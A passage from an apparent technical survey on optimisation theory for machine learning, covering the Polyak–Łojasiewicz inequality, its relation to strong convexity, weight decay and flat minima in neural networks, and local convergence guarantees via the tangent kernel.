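If they tilt in opposite directions, to v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, the output is wrong only in a thin wedge of inputs where one neuron is active and the other is not. Both the width of the wedge and the typical error inside it are proportional to ε. For small ε this gives

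loss ≈ 4ε³/(3π) ≈ 0.42ε³,
squared gradient norm ≈ 8ε⁴/π² ≈ 0.81ε⁴.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the loss, so μ can be at most about 0.95ε. This bound goes to zero with ε, so no positive μ works for all ε. One-point strong convexity fails at the same points because its constant there can be at most 0.64ε.

A loss can have a curve of minimisers and still satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. For the two-weight loss, the squared gradient equals 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so the inequality holds near (1, 1) with μ close to 2. The inequality fails for the student because the loss has zero curvature in directions that lead to no other minimiser.

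These theorems concern the expected loss over all Gaussian inputs. On a finite training set, a small enough change to the weights doesn't switch any neuron on or off for any example. Since the outgoing weights are fixed, the student's training loss is therefore a convex quadratic near a typical exact fit. But the region where this holds shrinks as the training set grows, and the downward curvature reappears as kinks at its edges.

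Most directions are better behaved than the ones in the example. Suppose the student has q neurons for each teacher neuron, all equal to vᵢ/q, and each moves a small distance of at most ε perpendicular to itself. Let gᵢ be the sum of the moves in group i and g the sum of all of them. Safran and colleagues prove that the curvature along the combined move, multiplied by its squared length, is at least

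¼‖g‖² + ¼(1 − 2/π) Σ‖gᵢ‖²,

up to an error of order ε^2.5. This is zero only if the moves cancel within every group. For independent random moves with mean zero, the formula averages 0.34 times the squared length, so exact cancellation is rare.

Curvature in most directions still guarantees convergence, but the guaranteed rate is much slower. Safran and colleagues analyse gradient descent with a small random push at each step, which moves the parameters away from points where the moves cancel. They assume that the curvature bound holds without the error term throughout a neighbourhood of the minimiser. They conjecture that this is true for the student network and check it numerically. Under this assumption, the number of steps needed to bring the squared distance from the minimiser below δ grows like 1/δ⁴ times a logarithm, whereas under strong convexity it would grow only like the logarithm.

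In practice, the student with strongly convex minima (m = k) is harder to train than students with extra neurons. In earlier experiments with students of up to 20 neurons, Safran and Shamir found that gradient descent often got stuck in poor local minima when m = k, much less often when m = k + 1, and never when m = k + 2. Safran and colleagues partly explain why extra neurons help. If a student with at most k neurons is at a local minimum that is not global, and its weight vectors have total length at most k, then it has at least one neuron that can be split into two parallel pieces to turn the minimum into a saddle, from which gradient descent can escape. They also trained students with m = k from 6 to 100, using 500 random starts for each size. Every poor minimum they found met the length condition, and splitting any of its neurons would have produced a saddle.

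### What weight decay repairs

Weight decay removes the flat direction from the two-weight network. The loss becomes

½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²),

and the penalty favours equal weights, because a² + b² is smallest for a given positive product when a = b. For λ between 0 and 1, exactly two minimisers remain: a = b = √(1 − λ), and the same point with both signs reversed. The Hessian at each is

[ 1  1 − 2λ ]
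[ 1 − 2λ  1 ]

with eigenvalues 2 − 2λ and 2λ. For small λ, then, the least curvature is 2λ, and the loss is strongly convex near each minimiser. With λ = 0.01, the minimisers are at ±(0.995, 0.995) and the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, so the local condition number is 99.

The loss as a whole remains nonconvex for every λ, because at a = b = t the curvature along (1, −1) is 1 + λ − t², which is negative when t² > 1 + λ.

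Adding a second hidden neuron brings the flat direction back. The prediction becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the penalty again makes each neuron's two weights equal, so the minimisers satisfy

a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ and a₁² + a₂² = 1 − λ.

They form a circle. Moving around it transfers work from one neuron to the other without changing the prediction or the penalty.

The circle is an instance of a symmetry that all linear networks share if their hidden layers have at least two neurons. Take two consecutive weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and a rotation R. Replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ leaves their product unchanged:

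(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂W₁, because RᵀR is the identity.

A rotation preserves lengths, so it does not change the sum of squared weights either. Since R can be arbitrarily close to the identity, a non-zero minimiser has other minimisers arbitrarily close to it, however large λ is. The attention layer with 262,144 flat directions keeps 130,048 of them under weight decay, because a 128 × 128 rotation has 128 × 127/2 = 8,128 free parameters.

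Convergence can still be fast when strong convexity fails. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions on the widths and the penalty, the distance from a nearby point to the set of stationary points is at most a constant times the gradient norm. Strong convexity gives the same kind of bound for the distance to a single minimiser. The paper's bound is enough to derive linear convergence to a stationary point, but not to determine which one.

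Splitting a neuron preserves the output of a ReLU network, whereas rotations generally do not, because they mix the neurons' inputs before the ReLU acts. For any c between 0 and 1, a neuron with weights (w, b) can be replaced by two neurons with weights √c·(w, b) and √(1 − c)·(w, b). These contribute fractions c and 1 − c of the original neuron's output, and their squared weights add up to the original total. Any non-zero minimiser with an unused neuron therefore lies on a curve of minimisers.

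For two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows how to find every global minimiser by solving a convex problem and then reordering, splitting or merging neurons. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) also describes the set of minimisers up to these operations. Weight decay makes this set smaller. For networks with one-dimensional inputs, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must have the same absolute value, which rules out rescaling. The connections between the remaining minimisers depend on the network's width, and *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) identifies critical widths at which they change.

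With batch normalisation, weight decay can even remove the minimisers. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input to a fixed variance, so shrinking the weights before it lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. The penalised loss keeps falling as those weights approach zero, where the normalisation is undefined. (Practical versions add a small constant to the variance, which makes the symmetry only approximate.)

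### Milne's region of piecewise strong convexity

Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, proves that weight decay outweighs all the downward curvature of the training loss in one region of weight space. The theorem covers ReLU networks with any number H of hidden layers, one output and no bias terms. The training loss ℓ(W) is half the mean squared error, where W denotes all the weights.

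To derive the region, fix which neurons are active on which examples. The prediction is then a product of H + 1 matrices, and its second derivative comes from changing two layers at once. There are H(H + 1) ordered pairs of layers, and the other H − 1 layers multiply each pair's effect. Let r be the greatest length of any input and s the largest factor by which any one layer can stretch a vector. Milne shows that the curvature of ℓ in any direction is at least

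−√2 H(H + 1) r sᴴ⁻¹ √ℓ(W).

The bound approaches zero as the training loss does, because the downward curvature is proportional to the errors. Weight decay adds λ, so the total curvature is at least θ, which here is a number between 0 and λ, throughout the region

U(λ, θ) = { W : sᴴ⁻¹ √ℓ(W) < (λ − θ) / (√2 H(H + 1) r) }.

In this region the penalised loss is piecewise strongly convex. Each pattern of active neurons defines a piece of weight space, and on each piece the loss equals a smooth function whose Hessian eigenvalues are at least θ. This is weaker than strong convexity because the slope can drop abruptly where pieces meet. For example, x² − 2|x| has curvature 2 on both sides of zero, but it has a peak at zero and two minimisers, at 1 and −1. Milne proves that every local minimum in U is isolated, and that every stationary point in U where the loss is differentiable is a local minimum.

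U contains every exact fit to the training data and, for H > 1, a neighbourhood of the point where all weights are zero. But exact fits do not generally minimise the penalised loss, and the minimisers that matter lie outside U. To see this, scale one layer of a non-zero minimiser by a factor 1 + t. All predictions scale by the same factor, whichever layer we choose. The derivative of the penalised loss at t = 0 must vanish, which gives

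λ‖Wᵢ‖² = −(average of error × prediction) for every layer i.

All layers therefore have the same sum of squared weights, q. The average size of the errors is at most √(2ℓ), and no prediction exceeds r times the product of the layers' stretch factors. Two of these factors are each at most √q and the other H − 1 are at most s, so

λq ≤ √(2ℓ) · r · q · sᴴ⁻¹.

Dividing by q shows that sᴴ⁻¹√ℓ is at least λ/(√2 r) at every non-zero minimiser. A network is in U only if this quantity is less than λ/(√2 H(H + 1) r), which is at most half as large. U can therefore contain no minimiser except the network with all weights zero.

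Milne gives a condition on λ under which U contains all global minimisers. For linear networks, Milne also uses rotations to prove that U has no non-zero stationary points. For ReLU networks too, the scaling argument implies that the condition can hold only when the penalty is so strong that the zero network is the best one.

The bound is conservative. In the two-weight network, √ℓ at the minimisers is λ/√2, exactly twice the limit for U, yet the loss is strongly convex around them. U is also very thin for realistic penalties. With two hidden layers, r = s = 1 and λ = 0.0001, a network belongs to U only if its training loss is below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Milne found the condition hard to satisfy in larger networks that also performed well on test data, and so measured curvature along training paths instead.

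## The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality: proofs that need less

The proof that gradient descent converges quickly uses strong convexity only once, to show that the slope is steep wherever the excess loss is large. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality is exactly this condition. It holds for every least-squares problem, even one with infinitely many solutions, and for some losses that are not convex. It does not guarantee a unique minimiser, and it is too weak to prove that Nesterov's method converges faster than gradient descent. Smooth losses that satisfy it everywhere have a very restricted shape, which rules out the losses of standard neural networks.

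### The inequality and the proof

A differentiable loss f with lowest value f* satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ > 0 if

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(θ) − f*) for all θ.

Every μ-strongly convex loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with the same μ, as shown in the section on speed. Garrigos and Gower derive it by applying the strong convexity inequality only to θ and the minimiser, whereas strong convexity requires that inequality to hold for every pair of points.

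Combining the PL inequality with the drop in loss that smoothness guarantees gives linear convergence, as in the section on speed. Gradient descent with step size 1/L needs at most κ log(initial excess/ε) steps to bring the excess loss down to ε, where κ = L/μ and μ is now the PL constant. This part of the proof uses neither convexity nor a unique minimiser.

One cannot weaken the assumption much further. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, the excess loss falls at the rate ‖∇f‖², so the PL inequality holds exactly when this rate is at least 2μ times the excess loss everywhere. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method* proves that the inequality is also necessary for linear convergence of gradient descent with fixed steps.

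For stochastic gradients, the PL inequality gives the same pattern as strong convexity. If the noise in the gradient has variance at most σ² and the step size η is at most 1/L, the expected excess loss after t steps is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ(f(θ₀) − f*) + ηLσ²/(2μ),

as Karimi and colleagues prove in a 2026 retrospective on their work. Their original theorem bounded the size of the gradients instead, which contradicts the PL inequality over the whole parameter space, just as it contradicts strong convexity.

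### Least squares and a wavy parabola

For linear regression with Hessian H, write v for the difference between θ and any minimiser. The gradient is Hv and the excess loss is ½⟨v, Hv⟩. If H has eigenvalues λᵢ and v has components vᵢ along its eigenvectors, then

‖∇f‖² = Σ λᵢ²vᵢ² and 2(f − f*) = Σ λᵢvᵢ².

Let λ₊ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. Each λᵢ is either zero or at least λ₊, so λᵢ² ≥ λ₊λᵢ for every i, and the PL inequality holds with μ = λ₊. Flat directions, where λᵢ = 0, don't affect the inequality because they contribute nothing to either sum. The argument needs at least one non-zero eigenvalue, which exists unless every feature of every example is zero.

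This can change κ abruptly. The two features with correlation 0.999 in the section on linear models gave eigenvalues of 1.999 and 0.001, so κ was 1,999. If the second feature were an exact copy of the first, the eigenvalues would be 2 and 0, and the PL version of κ would be 1. Gradient descent would then be fast because it would no longer have to find the difference between the two coefficients.

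*Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) shows that the inequality also holds for any linear model whose loss is strongly convex in the predictions. For logistic regression, the result holds only on bounded sets, because the loss's curvature approaches zero as scores become extreme.

Their nonconvex example is f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x, a parabola with waves on it. Its slope is 2x + 3 sin 2x, and its curvature, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8. At a stationary point sin 2x = −2x/3, which requires |2x| ≤ 3. Since 3 < π, sin 2x has the same sign as 2x throughout this range, while −2x/3 has the opposite sign, so the only stationary point is x = 0.

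The ratio of the squared slope to twice the loss is therefore positive for every non-zero x. It tends to 8 as x approaches 0 and to 2 as x goes to infinity, so it has a positive lower bound. Its minimum, about 0.175 near x = ±2.2, is the largest valid μ. The paper gives a smaller value, 1/32. Starting from x = 3 with step size 1/8, gradient descent slows near x = 2.2 but still reaches x = 0.017 in eight steps.

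### 1963 and 2016

Boris Polyak published the inequality in 1963 as a condition under which gradient descent converges linearly. The same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this kind near each of its critical points, possibly with a different exponent. Leżański, also in 1963, used such a condition for gradient methods in infinite-dimensional spaces.

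Machine learning researchers mostly used other substitutes for strong convexity until Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt asked which assumption gives the simplest proof of linear convergence for least squares. They first called their answer "strong invexity", learned that the name already had another meaning, and then found the condition in the two 1963 papers. One conference rejected their paper, partly because of a technical error. The corrected version, published in 2016, won a Test of Time award ten years later. In *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (2026), Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock count nearly a thousand papers from 2025 alone that mention the inequality.

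### From strong convexity to quadratic growth

Many other conditions lie between strong convexity and quadratic growth, and three of them matter here. Each uses θₚ, the minimiser nearest to θ, and must hold for some μ > 0 and all θ.

| Condition | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨∇f(θ), θ − θₚ⟩ ≥ μ‖θ − θₚ‖² |
| Error bound | ‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ μ‖θ − θₚ‖ |
| PL inequality | ‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(θ) − f*) |
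| Quadratic growth | f(θ) − f* ≥ (μ/2)‖θ − θₚ‖² |

For L-smooth losses, the order is

strong convexity ⇒ restricted secant inequality ⇒ error bound ⇔ PL inequality ⇒ quadratic growth.

The constant can change from one condition to the next. For example, an error bound with constant μ guarantees the PL inequality only with constant μ²/L. The 2016 paper proved these implications. The retrospective adds counterexamples, found with the help of the AI model Gemini, which show that none of the one-way implications can be reversed. If the loss is convex, the four conditions in the table are equivalent, though still weaker than strong convexity.

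The step from the PL inequality to quadratic growth has an elegant proof. Follow gradient flow from θ and watch the square root of the excess loss. It falls at the rate

‖∇f‖² / (2√(f − f*)) ≥ √(μ/2) ‖∇f‖,

where the inequality is PL again. The parameters move at speed ‖∇f‖, so each unit of distance lowers the square root by at least √(μ/2). The whole path therefore has length at most √(2(f(θ) − f*)/μ). It ends at a minimiser, so the nearest minimiser is no further away than that, which is quadratic growth. Combining this with the PL inequality gives the error bound with the same μ.

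Both distance bounds from the section on stability therefore still hold. An ε-minimiser lies within √(2ε/μ) of some minimiser, and a point with gradient norm g lies within g/μ of one. Polyak also showed that gradient descent converges linearly to a single minimiser, which depends on the starting point.

The restricted secant inequality requires the downhill direction to point at least partly towards the nearest minimiser. The PL inequality does not. The retrospective's example is a spiral that its authors call the "toilet flush", written here with r for the distance from the origin and φ for the angle:

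f = r²(1 + ½ sin(φ − 10 log r)).

At (0.98, −0.20), the inner product of the gradient with the direction away from the minimiser at the origin is −3.1, so a small gradient descent step moves away from the minimiser. Gradient descent still converges linearly because the loss falls quickly all along the spiral.

Quadratic growth does not even guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum. The retrospective gives the example of a loss with slope x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1), whose value grows quadratically around its minimum at 0. The slope is also zero at x = 2, where the loss is 0.84, and gradient descent from x = 3 with a step size of at most 1/L never gets past that point.

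Such a stationary point must lie some distance from the minimisers if the loss has continuous second derivatives. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) proves that for these losses the PL inequality, the error bound and quadratic growth are equivalent close to a minimiser, apart from an arbitrarily small change in μ. All three hold exactly when the minimisers form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive in every direction perpendicular to it. A practical local test is therefore to check that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the dimension of the set of minimisers. The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² passes at (1, 1), where it has one zero eigenvalue and a curve of minimisers. The quartic x⁴ fails because it has a zero eigenvalue at its only minimiser.

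### Checking and combining

Away from the minimisers, no comparable test exists. One can ensure strong convexity by bounding the Hessian's eigenvalues below by a positive constant or by adding a strongly convex term to a convex loss, but Karimi and colleagues know of no similarly simple way to recognise a PL loss. *Square distance functions are Polyak-Łojasiewicz* (2023) notes that most papers on PL functions give only a few toy examples of nonconvex PL functions.

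The sum of two PL losses need not be a PL loss. For example, x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the PL inequality, and so does a copy of it shifted π to the right. Their sum is symmetric about x = π/2, so its slope there is zero, and its curvature is −8. That point is therefore a local maximum, which the PL inequality forbids because any point with zero gradient must have zero excess loss. A training loss is an average over examples, so it may violate the inequality even if every example's loss satisfies it.

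Weight decay can also destroy the PL property. If we centre the wavy parabola at x = 20 and add weight decay with λ = 0.1, the result has one minimum near 19.7 and a worse one near 17.6. In contrast, adding weight decay to a strongly convex function always makes it more strongly convex.

### Momentum and the worst case

For strongly convex losses, Nesterov's method replaces κ by √κ in the number of steps. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) proves that no method based on gradients alone can do this for all PL losses. Once κ is large enough, every such method needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) gradients on some PL loss with enough parameters. Gradient descent achieves this rate, so no other such method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

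The hard loss is a chain, like the one in the section on speed, in which each coordinate is tied to its neighbour. Each coordinate x also has its own term, ½x² altered so that its slope is zero at one extra point, where that coordinate starts. At first the loss has a nonzero slope in only one coordinate, and each new gradient can set at most one more in motion. The coordinates come in blocks of T, and the starting values shrink by a factor of 7/8 from one block to the next, so reaching accuracy ε requires work on a number of blocks proportional to log(1/ε). The PL constant of the chain is of order 1/T, so each block takes on the order of κ gradients.

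The same holds for weaker inequalities that bound the excess loss by a multiple of ‖∇f‖ᵅ, where 1 ≤ α < 2. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) shows that gradient descent then needs on the order of (1/ε)^((2 − α)/α) steps, and that no deterministic gradient method improves on this order. The quartic x⁴ satisfies such an inequality with α = 4/3, so the number of steps is of order 1/√ε, which matches the 1/t² decay found earlier.

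Two results from 2026 recover acceleration under extra conditions. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions*, assume continuous second derivatives and a start close enough to a minimiser. Nesterov's method then shrinks the distance to a minimiser by a factor arbitrarily close to

1 − 2/√(3κ + 1)

per step, where κ comes from the largest and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian there. For κ = 100 the factor is 0.885, compared with 0.980 for gradient descent with its best constant step. The theorem does not specify how close the start must be.

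Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, adds a condition that applies everywhere. The loss must have a single minimiser, and the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to that minimiser must be at least some a > 0. A randomised version of Nesterov's method then has a better guarantee than gradient descent, with high probability and up to a constant factor, if

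a ≥ (L₀/μ₀)^(1/4) √(μ/L),

where the excess loss always lies between μ₀/2 and L₀/2 times the squared distance to the minimiser. With κ = 10,000 and L₀/μ₀ = 16, a cosine of 0.02 is enough, so the downhill direction may be almost perpendicular to the right one. Hermant also proves a version that requires good aim only on average along the path.

The threshold is far from sharp on easy problems. On the bowl ½(x² + 100y²), a is 0.198, below the threshold of 0.316, so the theorem guarantees no speedup, although Nesterov's method is much faster than gradient descent there. Hermant explains that the bound combines the worst aim and the flattest slope, which occur at different points of the bowl. The result still improves on strong quasar-convexity, the usual candidate for an intermediate assumption, which requires a weakened strong convexity inequality between each point and the minimiser. Hermant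 shows that the hard loss of Yue and colleagues is also strongly quasar-convex, so strong quasar-convexity cannot guarantee the acceleration that strong convexity does.

### Stability without a unique minimiser

If θ minimises the training loss and no example's loss has a slope above G, then after one of the n examples is replaced, the new training loss has a gradient of norm at most 2G/n at θ. If the new loss satisfies the PL inequality, then by the error bound one of its minimisers lies within 2G/(μn) of θ. Strong convexity gave the same distance, but under the PL inequality, training on the new dataset may return a different minimiser, arbitrarily far away. For example, if one feature in a regression is zero in every training example, its coefficient can take any value without changing the training loss, but that value affects the prediction for any new example where the feature is non-zero.

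The PL inequality does not guarantee uniform stability for every method that finds a minimiser. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) uses a weaker notion of stability that is still enough to control the gap between training and test loss. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) summarises the result as showing that, under conditions such as the PL inequality, any optimiser that converges to a global minimum is stable. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2022) proves a bound for gradient descent on smooth losses when the model can fit the training data exactly.

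The exact-fit case has a short proof, which also exposes its weakness. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that the model can always fit n examples with zero loss. Let θ′ fit a dataset exactly, and let ℓ be its loss on a fresh example z. Now swap z into the dataset. The other examples have zero loss and zero gradient at θ′, so the new training loss there is ℓ/n and its gradient is ∇ℓ/n. The PL inequality for the new dataset gives

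‖∇ℓ‖²/n² ≥ 2μℓ/n, and hence ℓ ≤ G²/(2μn).

This bounds the test loss of every exact fit, whichever one the training method finds.

However, μ may depend on n. If each example's loss is L-smooth, a gradient step lowers ℓ by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2L), and ℓ cannot fall below zero, so ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2Lℓ. Substituting this above shows that either ℓ = 0 or μ ≤ L/n. So if the model still makes an error on a fresh example, the bound G²/(2μn) is at least G²/(2L), however much data there is. Linear regression with more features than examples has the same problem. If the feature vectors have length at most 1 and are linearly independent, the n non-zero eigenvalues of H add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/n. Stability bounds of order 1/(μn) are therefore of little use in the over-parameterised setting, although convergence can still be linear there.

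One can also assume the PL inequality for the expected loss on new data. The excess test loss is then at most g²/(2μ), where g is the norm of that loss's gradient. If g is of order 1/√n, the excess is of order 1/n, and if g is of order 1/n, the excess is of order 1/n². *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n^2)* (2024) bounds the difference between training and test gradients, which helps bound g. Its main theorems on that difference require neither smoothness nor the PL inequality.

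### The shape of smooth PL losses

*Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity* (Ben Nejma, 2025) proves that if a PL loss has continuous second derivatives and a bounded set of minimisers, it has only one minimiser and is strongly convex in a region around it. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had already proved this in a blog post.

The proof combines two facts about the set of minimisers. The first is that the set has no boundary. At a minimiser, moving a small distance t along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue c raises the loss by about ½ct² and produces a slope of about ct. The PL inequality then requires c² ≥ μc, so c is either zero or at least μ. Eigenvalues vary continuously, so they cannot move from one case to the other. Every minimiser therefore has the same number of flat directions (those with c = 0), and the set is a smooth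 surface (or curve, or isolated point) without boundary.

The second is that the set of minimisers can be shrunk continuously to a point without leaving the set. Gradient flow carries every point of the parameter space continuously to a minimiser and leaves the minimisers where they are. Because the whole space can be shrunk to a point, applying the flow shows that the set of minimisers can be too. A circle or a sphere cannot be shrunk within itself in this way, and the only bounded surface without boundary, of any dimension, that can is a single point.

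Continuous second derivatives are essential. Half the squared distance to the interval [0, 1] satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1, and every point of the interval is a minimiser, but the second derivative jumps between 0 and 1 at each end. Boundedness is essential too. For any smooth function g, the loss (y − g(x))² satisfies the inequality with μ = 2, and its minimisers are the points on the graph of g. When g(x) = x², the minimisers form a parabola, so the loss is not convex.

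Boumal and colleagues determine the form of all infinitely differentiable PL losses on ordinary parameter space. Each can be written as

f(θ) = f* + ‖F(θ)‖²,

where F has k outputs whose gradients are linearly independent at every θ, and k is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of minimisers. This is a nonlinear least-squares problem in which every target can be met exactly. If the set of minimisers can be smoothly straightened into a flat space, as it always can when its dimension is at most 2, then a smooth change of coordinates turns the entire loss into a sum of squares of some of the coordinates. For (y − x²)², the new coordinates are x and y − x², and the loss becomes a trough. From dimension 3 upwards there are exceptions, including the Whitehead manifold, a space that can be shrunk to a point but is not equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

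Not every least-squares loss ½‖F(w)‖² satisfies the PL inequality. For example, the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero gradient at the origin, but its value there is ½, above its minimum of 0. The inequality holds everywhere if the smallest singular value of F's matrix of derivatives stays above a fixed positive number.

Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, extends the theorem to losses that satisfy the inequality with a constant that may shrink as the excess loss grows. For every level ρ, some positive constant must work wherever the excess loss is at most ρ. One of Sontag's examples is the logistic loss

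log(1 + eᶿ) + log(1 + e^(−2θ)),

which grows without limit in both directions while its slope tends to 1 and −2. No single μ can work for all θ, but every bounded level has one. The loss far from the minimum grows only linearly, so quadratic growth survives only near it. Separable data remain outside even this extension. For log(1 + e^(−θ)), the squared slope shrinks like the square of the loss, and there is no minimiser.

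### Strong convexity in disguise?

Karimi and colleagues report the criticism of their work that PL losses are "basically" strongly convex, and they partly accept it. The theorems support this criticism with respect to the shape of the loss. A smooth PL loss with a bounded set of minimisers has one minimiser and no other stationary points, and a change of coordinates turns it into a round bowl.

But a change of coordinates can stretch some regions enormously, so it preserves neither μ nor L. Ben Nejma notes that "essentially" in the title refers to topology, not to optimisation. The lower bound of Yue and colleagues shows the difference, since their hard loss has a unique minimiser and yet resists acceleration. (It does not have continuous second derivatives, so Ben Nejma's theorem does not apply to it directly.)

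The PL inequality adds the most generality over strong convexity where the minimisers form an unbounded set, which is also where people most need a substitute for it. A linear regression with more features than examples has a flat space of solutions. Strong convexity gives no guarantee there, while the PL inequality gives a linear rate, though possibly with a tiny μ. A nonlinear model with more parameters than examples can have a curved surface of exact fits, and then the loss is not even convex. An example is (y − x²)², which still satisfies the PL inequality.

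### Why network losses fail globally

A PL loss has no stationary points except global minimisers, but a standard network's loss always has a stationary point where the network makes its best constant prediction. For a network with one output, any number of hidden layers and squared error, this point has all the weights at zero, the output's bias at the average label, and the hidden biases at any non-zero values. Every example then produces the same activations in the last hidden layer. The gradient for each weight into the output is the average error, which is zero, times one of these activations. All the other weights and the hidden biases affect the output only through weights that are zero, so their gradients are also zero.

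The loss at this stationary point is half the variance of the labels. The PL inequality therefore fails for every network that can do better than predict a constant. In the two-weight network, which has no biases, the corresponding point is the origin. This network's squared gradient equals 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so the largest possible μ shrinks to zero as both weights approach zero.

Weight decay does not help a network satisfy the inequality. It bounds the set of minimisers, so by Ben Nejma's theorem a network with a smooth activation function could satisfy the inequality only if it had exactly one minimiser. But swapping two different neurons in a minimiser produces another. In the linear network with two hidden neurons from the previous section, weight decay leaves a full circle of minimisers, which the theorem excludes.

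The 2016 paper acknowledged that deep networks have bad stationary points and proposed using the inequality only near a minimiser. The inequality can hold on a much larger region around a minimiser than strong convexity does. The wavy parabola, for example, is strongly convex only for |x| below about 0.96, but it satisfies the PL inequality on the whole line. For neural networks, the inequality may hold near the minimisers, but it can fail even there, as it does for the student network with one neuron too many.

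## Weaker guarantees for neural networks: local inequalities and stationary points

A standard network's loss violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality at some points, but gradient descent may never go near them. If the inequality holds throughout a large enough ball around the starting point, gradient descent still converges linearly to an exact fit. The known proofs that it holds apply only to extremely wide networks or very few training examples. Weaker conditions hold for more realistic networks, but may leave an error that never vanishes. Smoothness alone guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen where the loss is still high.

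### The PL inequality in a ball

Liu and colleagues call the local version PL*. A loss f that is never negative satisfies it on a set S, with constant μ > 0, if

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μf(θ) for all θ in S.

The right-hand side contains the loss itself instead of the excess loss, so every stationary point in S must have zero loss.

For squared error, the constant comes from the first derivatives of the network. Take f(θ) = ½Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over the n training examples, and write e for the vector of the n errors. Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the prediction ŷᵢ with respect to the parameters. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀe, so

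‖∇f‖² = eᵀJJᵀe ≥ λ_min‖e‖² = 2λ_min f,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K = JJᵀ. This n × n matrix is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ, which determines how much a small gradient step on one example changes the prediction on the other. PL* holds on S with μ equal to the lowest value of λ_min there, provided that this is positive.

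The kernel can have a positive smallest eigenvalue only if the n gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least n parameters. Liu and colleagues use a dimension count to argue that, when there are more parameters than examples, the points where the kernel is singular typically form a set of dimension only n − 1. They therefore expect PL*, with a small enough μ, to hold on most of the parameter space.

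In the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², the prediction ab has gradient (b, a), so the kernel is the single number a² + b². It equals 2 at the minimiser (1, 1) and is zero only at the origin, the bad stationary point from the previous section.

The path-length argument from the previous section explains how large the ball must be. Under the PL inequality, gradient flow from θ₀ travels a distance of at most √(2f(θ₀)/μ). If this is less than the radius r of a ball on which PL* holds, the flow can't leave the ball, and it ends at an exact fit inside it. The condition is

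2f(θ₀) < μr².

The argument proves that an exact fit exists rather than assuming it. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size η. Their ball has radius 2G‖e₀‖/μ, where e₀ is the initial error vector and G bounds how fast the vector of predictions changes with the parameters. After t steps, the loss is at most (1 − ημ)ᵗ times its initial value.

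Three starting points in the two-weight network show what the condition can and can't detect:

| Start (a, b) | Kernel | Error ab − 1 | Some ball meets the condition | Gradient descent with small steps ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.2) | 2.88 | 0.44 | yes | (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.99 | no | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | no | the origin |

For the first start, with r = 0.4, the kernel is at least 1.68 throughout the ball, so the path is at most 0.34 long and stays inside. The second start shows that the condition is not necessary, since the kernel grows along the path. At the third start, the kernel is as large as at the minimiser, yet gradient descent moves straight towards the one point where the kernel vanishes. A large kernel at the start is therefore not enough for the guarantee, which requires the kernel to stay large over the whole distance that training might cover.

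### Why width keeps the kernel nearly constant

Put m copies of the two-weight network side by side and divide their sum by √m:

ŷ = (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m.

The kernel is now ‖θ‖²/m. If the weights start as independent standard Gaussians, ‖θ‖² is close to 2m, so the kernel is close to 2 regardless of the width. Moving the parameters by a distance R changes ‖θ‖ by at most R, so it changes the square root of the kernel by at most R/√m.

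Suppose m = 10,000, the kernel starts at 2 and the initial error is 2. Within distance 1.5 of the start, the kernel never falls below 1.95, so the path to an exact fit is less than 1.44 long. Each of the 20,000 weights typically changes by about 0.01, compared with a typical starting size of 1. Together, these small changes produce the required change in the prediction.

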